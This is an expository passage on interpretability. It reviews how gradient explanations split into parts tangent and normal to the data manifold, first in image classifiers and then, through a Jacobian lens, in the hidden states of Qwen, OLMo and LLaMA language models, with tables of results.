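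*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proved a general version of the example. If the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional manifold in a D-dimensional space, then for any classifier and any target explanation there is another classifier that agrees with the first on the manifold and has nearly the target explanation. When explanations are scaled so that their entries lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference from the target is at most d/D. For a 10-dimensional manifold of images with 1,024 pixels, this bound is less than 0.01. The theorem is about smooth functions in general, so it does not guarantee that a network of a given size can compute the second classifier. As a remedy, Anders and colleagues proposed keeping only the part of each explanation tangent to the manifold.

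This remedy depends on the manifold hypothesis. If the data are isolated points, the function's values at those points don't determine even the tangent part of the gradient. For example, the functions x and x + sin(2πx) agree at every whole number, but their slopes there are 1 and about 7.3. The tangent part counts as fixed only if one assumes that the data are a sample from a continuous surface and that the function's behaviour on the rest of that surface matters too.

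### Image classifiers

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of an explanation is tangent to the image manifold. They trained a generator that produces handwritten digits from ten numbers, so its images form a 10-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional pixel space, and the tangent space at each image is known. They divided the length of the explanation's tangent part by the length of the whole explanation. A random vector would score about √(10/1024), or 0.1.

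The gradient of an ordinary classifier scored 0.31, and input × gradient scored 0.40. After adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, the gradient scored 0.68. By Pythagoras' theorem, a score of 0.31 means that 90% of the gradient's squared length is normal to the surface. At 0.68, 54% is still normal to it.

In a user study, participants chose the tangent part as more structured than the normal part in 580 of 600 comparisons, and never chose the normal part. The set-up partly explains this result. The tangent part always combines ten ways the generator can alter a digit, so it resembles pen strokes whatever the classifier does. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that a random tangent vector also looks structured, and conclude that a good explanation has to be tangent but that being tangent is not enough.

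They also proved that an accurate classifier can have gradients that are not tangent to the data manifold, by constructing a problem where a classifier makes no errors and its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold almost half the time. In their digit classifier, the share of the gradient tangent to the manifold rose quickly early in training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely.

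*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) explains where the normal part comes from when the data lie in a flat subspace. Training never changes the components of the first-layer weights perpendicular to that subspace, so they keep their random initial values. The 5 in g could be one of these initial values. Since y is 0 in all the data, the model's errors during training would not change it.

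A penalty on large gradients does change it. The squared length of the gradient is 1 for f and 26 for g, so such a penalty favours f although both functions fit the data equally well. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) use this argument in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* to explain why robust training makes gradients more nearly tangent to the manifold. Shrinking the tangent part of the gradient makes the labels harder to fit, but shrinking the normal part does not. As they strengthened the penalty in a classifier of small photographs, its sensitivity to normal changes fell first. Its sensitivity to tangent changes fell only under much stronger penalties, along with its accuracy. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a related account for two-layer networks, in which adversarial training acts like a penalty that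 makes saliency maps sparse.

So in image classifiers, the normal part can be mostly noise from initialisation or close to zero, depending on how the network was trained.

### The shape that linear concepts imply

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey et al.) applies the distinction between tangent and normal directions to the hidden states of language models. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, under which hidden states are positive sums of a few concept directions. Hidden states would then form a stratified space, as Robinson, Dey and Sweet proposed for token embeddings. The positive combinations of two directions form a flat wedge with its tip at the origin, and those of k directions form a k-dimensional cone. Different sets of concepts give different cones, which meet where the coefficients of some concepts reach zero.

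At a point h inside one of these cones, the tangent space consists of all combinations of the active concepts' directions, so it contains h itself. This is unusual. On a circle around the origin, for example, h is perpendicular to the tangent direction, so its projection onto that direction is zero.

This suggests a way to separate linear concepts from curved ones without knowing what the concepts are. Suppose a state h = (3, 2, 0) represents a linear concept with strength 3 along the first axis, and a second concept as a position on a circle of radius 2 in the plane of the other two axes. The tangent directions at h are the first and third axes, so the tangent part of h is (3, 0, 0), the linear concept, and the normal part is (0, 2, 0), the position on the circle.

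The test detects whether states can get longer or shorter without leaving the set, not whether the set is flat. If the radius of the circle also varied, the second concept would fill a flat ring, and the tangent part would be the whole of h. The curved surface of a cone also passes the test. Mackey and colleagues describe the projection as a heuristic and do not guarantee that it captures every curved concept.

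They checked it on a small network with 16-dimensional hidden states, trained on two tasks at once. One was addition modulo 53, where the count returns to zero after 52. The other was to reproduce a list of eight numbers, only two of them nonzero. The network placed the numbers for addition on two circles, which took up four dimensions, and used eight other dimensions for the list. When they kept only the tangent part of the hidden state, the network still reproduced the list but did no better than chance at addition. When they kept only the normal part, it added perfectly but reproduced the list poorly.

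This is an easy case. The 12 dimensions fit into 16 at right angles, and the circles are centred on the origin, so their tangent part is almost exactly zero. A language model has far more concepts than dimensions, and a curve of another shape would have a larger tangent part.

### Reading words from hidden states

To find out what the two parts contain in a language model, Mackey and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens converts a hidden state into a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model produce, now or later. For each layer ℓ it uses one matrix:

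J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The derivative describes how the final hidden state at position t′ responds to a small change at layer ℓ and position t. The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ ≥ t. To read a state h, one multiplies it by J(ℓ) and then scores every token as the model does after its last layer. The logit lens, an older method, scores tokens directly from h.

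When the Anthropic researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists two limitations of the lens, which are that it reads only single tokens and that it works best within a certain range of layers.

An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. Averaging keeps the directions that have large effects and act the same way across positions and contexts, while inconsistent effects cancel. Mackey and colleagues also tried using the exact derivative at each state. This approximated the model's final output better in all three models they tested, but in OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B it was worse at finding intermediate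 concepts.

### Tangent and normal parts in three language models

Estimating a tangent space in a real model is difficult. Mackey and colleagues started from the current token and the 15 before it, found the 128 token embeddings nearest to each, and took the main directions in which these neighbours vary. They then used derivatives to map these directions to a later layer. The resulting spaces cover roughly 3% to 17% of the dimensions, depending on the model and layer.

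Given the evidence against a manifold of token embeddings, the starting directions are probably not tangent to one. But they still show how the hidden state would begin to move if recent tokens shifted towards similar ones, even if the tokens do not form a manifold.

The table gives the median rank of the expected word in the lens's list, where 1 is best, for six sets of test prompts. The three numbers for each set are for the whole state, its tangent part and its normal part.

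| Test | Qwen-2.5 7B | OLMo-2 7B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate step in a factual question | 5 / 3 / 12,723 | 15 / 29 / 19 | 16 / 23 / 104 |
| Intermediate result in arithmetic | 35 / 6 / 12,942 | 7 / 26 / 3 | 7 / 17 / 16 |
| Concepts in multilingual text | 6 / 5 / 704 | 9 / 7 / 48 | 3 / 3 / 41 |
| Corrected form of a misspelt word | 65.5 / 30.5 / 3,923.5 | 14.5 / 9 / 165.5 | 2 / 1 / 539.5 |
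| Rhyme in a couplet | 1.5 / 1.5 / 6,471 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 / 47 |
| Unstated concept, such as an emotion | 2,658 / 776 / 20,893 | 1,461.5 / 945 / 2,931 | 114.5 / 71.5 / 923.5 |

In 14 of the 18 cases, the tangent part works at least as well as the whole state, even though the projection discards most of the dimensions. One would expect this if the readable concepts are mostly linear and the normal part is mostly noise for the lens, but also if the tangent directions are just those in which hidden states vary most. Projecting onto the same number of high-variance directions would distinguish between the two explanations.

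The exceptions are the factual and arithmetic questions in OLMo and LLaMA. In arithmetic, OLMo's normal part works better than the whole state, while in LLaMA either part alone works worse than the whole, so the lens seems to need both. Mackey and colleagues connect this to the curved number representations found in other models. The connection is tentative because the arithmetic test has only 25 items and Qwen shows the opposite pattern. They also suspect that their estimate of OLMo's tangent spaces is poor, because it hardly overlaps with a second estimate based on nearby hidden states.

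The split also depends on how the researcher measures angles. When Mackey and colleagues rescaled LLaMA's activation space to give more weight to directions in which activations rarely vary, the normal part's average rank improved from 278.5 to 86.7. The researcher therefore partly chooses which directions count as normal, because a network's behaviour on data does not determine which directions are perpendicular.

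### Why a tangent-only lens works worse

These results led Mackey and colleagues to expect that the lens itself would work mainly through tangent directions. To test this, they removed the normal part of every derivative before averaging, which gives a tangent-only lens. In theory this lens has an appealing property. If concept directions are perpendicular and their strengths follow a half-normal distribution (the positive half of a bell curve), then within one cone, the tangent-only lens converts the direction cᵢ into

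(1/σᵢ²) × average of aᵢ × (output with concept i − output without it)

where aᵢ is the concept's strength and σᵢ sets its typical size. If the output grows by b for each unit of strength, the formula gives exactly b. It uses only outputs for states on the cone, so two networks that agree on all such states get the same tangent-only lens.

In practice the tangent-only lens was much worse. The table gives the median rank of the expected word over all 371 test items.

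| Lens | Qwen-2.5 7B | OLMo-2 7B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Jacobian lens | 24 | 14 | 5 |
| Tangent part only | 84 | 125 | 34 |
| Normal part only | 46 | 13 | 6 |
| Logit lens | 39 | 10 | 6 |

Mackey and colleagues found that the tangent parts of the derivatives cancel when averaged. They measured coherence, the squared size of the average divided by the average squared size, which is 1 if all the derivatives are equal and 0 if they cancel completely. In Qwen, the tangent parts were 88% as coherent as the full derivatives at layer 12, but 13% as coherent at layer 24. In LLaMA, this ratio fell from 66% at layer 4 to 13% at layer 24. The individual tangent parts did not become unusually small, so they are lost in the averaging.

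Such cancellation can occur even if the network's derivative is the same in every context, because the tangent spaces can still point in different directions, as they do around a circle. If the derivative is constant and the k-dimensional tangent spaces are spread evenly over d dimensions, averaging reduces the coherence to k/d. At layer 24, k/d is about 9% in Qwen and 8% in LLaMA, not far below the measured 13%. Variation in the tangent spaces between states could therefore cause much of the cancellation in these late layers.

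The linear representation hypothesis predicts this variation. The direction for "France" is tangent only at states where France is active, and normal at all others. If France is active in one state in 1,000, the tangent-only average gives its direction about a thousandth of its weight in the full lens. A concept active in half of all states keeps half its weight, so it would outweigh France 500 to 1 in a state that contains both at equal strength. The tangent-only lens would therefore do worst on specific words, which the tests check for. The low weight on these words also explains how the tangent part of a state can be easy to read with the full lens even though the tangent-only lens works badly.

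Other factors probably contribute. The tangent-only lens for Qwen was still improving as Mackey and colleagues added data, so part of its deficit may be sampling error. OLMo has the worst tangent-only lens but the least cancellation in its late layers, which suggests its poorly estimated tangent spaces are a separate problem. Anders and colleagues avoided the cancellation because they projected the explanation of one image at a time instead of averaging over a dataset.

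### Are the normal derivatives meaningful?

On one reading, the lens relies on something the model's behaviour does not determine. Mackey and colleagues extend the theorem of Anders and colleagues to show that two smooth functions can agree on every hidden state that occurs and still have almost arbitrarily different lenses. They also found that lens readouts can differ greatly between models with nearly the same outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this kind of problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit a system equally well.

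But a trained network is not an arbitrary smooth function. In OLMo and LLaMA, the normal-only lens finds the right words nearly as well as the full lens does, which would not happen if the network's normal derivatives were arbitrary. Mackey and colleagues attribute this to training, which favours simple functions and so constrains what the network does off the manifold.

The architecture may also partly explain this result. The residual stream carries every direction, tangent or normal, forward from layer to layer, so part of every derivative is the identity matrix. The logit lens uses only that part and does about as well as the normal-only lens in all three models.

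A stratified space also makes "off the manifold" less clear-cut. If a line is attached to a sheet, it may be perpendicular to the sheet at the join, but data along the line still determine the derivative in that direction. Likewise, adding a little "art" to a state without it leaves one cone but may enter another that the model often uses. The theorem of Mackey and colleagues assumes a single smooth manifold, so it does not cover this case. The model's behaviour on data may constrain some of the derivatives that they count as normal, at least for states close to a join.

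Interventions provide a different kind of evidence. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic researchers split the representation of each concept into a sparse combination of the lens's word directions, which contained only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They told the model to think of, say, a sport and then name it. When they swapped the first part for that of another sport, the new sport moved into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The lens therefore identifies directions that affect what this model reports, but this result does not establish whether the model's outputs on ordinary text would have been enough to determine those directions.

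One way to find out would be to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and compare their normal-only lenses. Each model has its own coordinates, but the lenses produce words, which can be compared directly. If the models' outputs were similar and their normal-only lenses gave the same words for the same prompts, training and architecture would be enough to determine the readout. If the words differed much more than those from the tangent-only lenses, the normal part would depend largely on initialisation, as in the two-layer networks.
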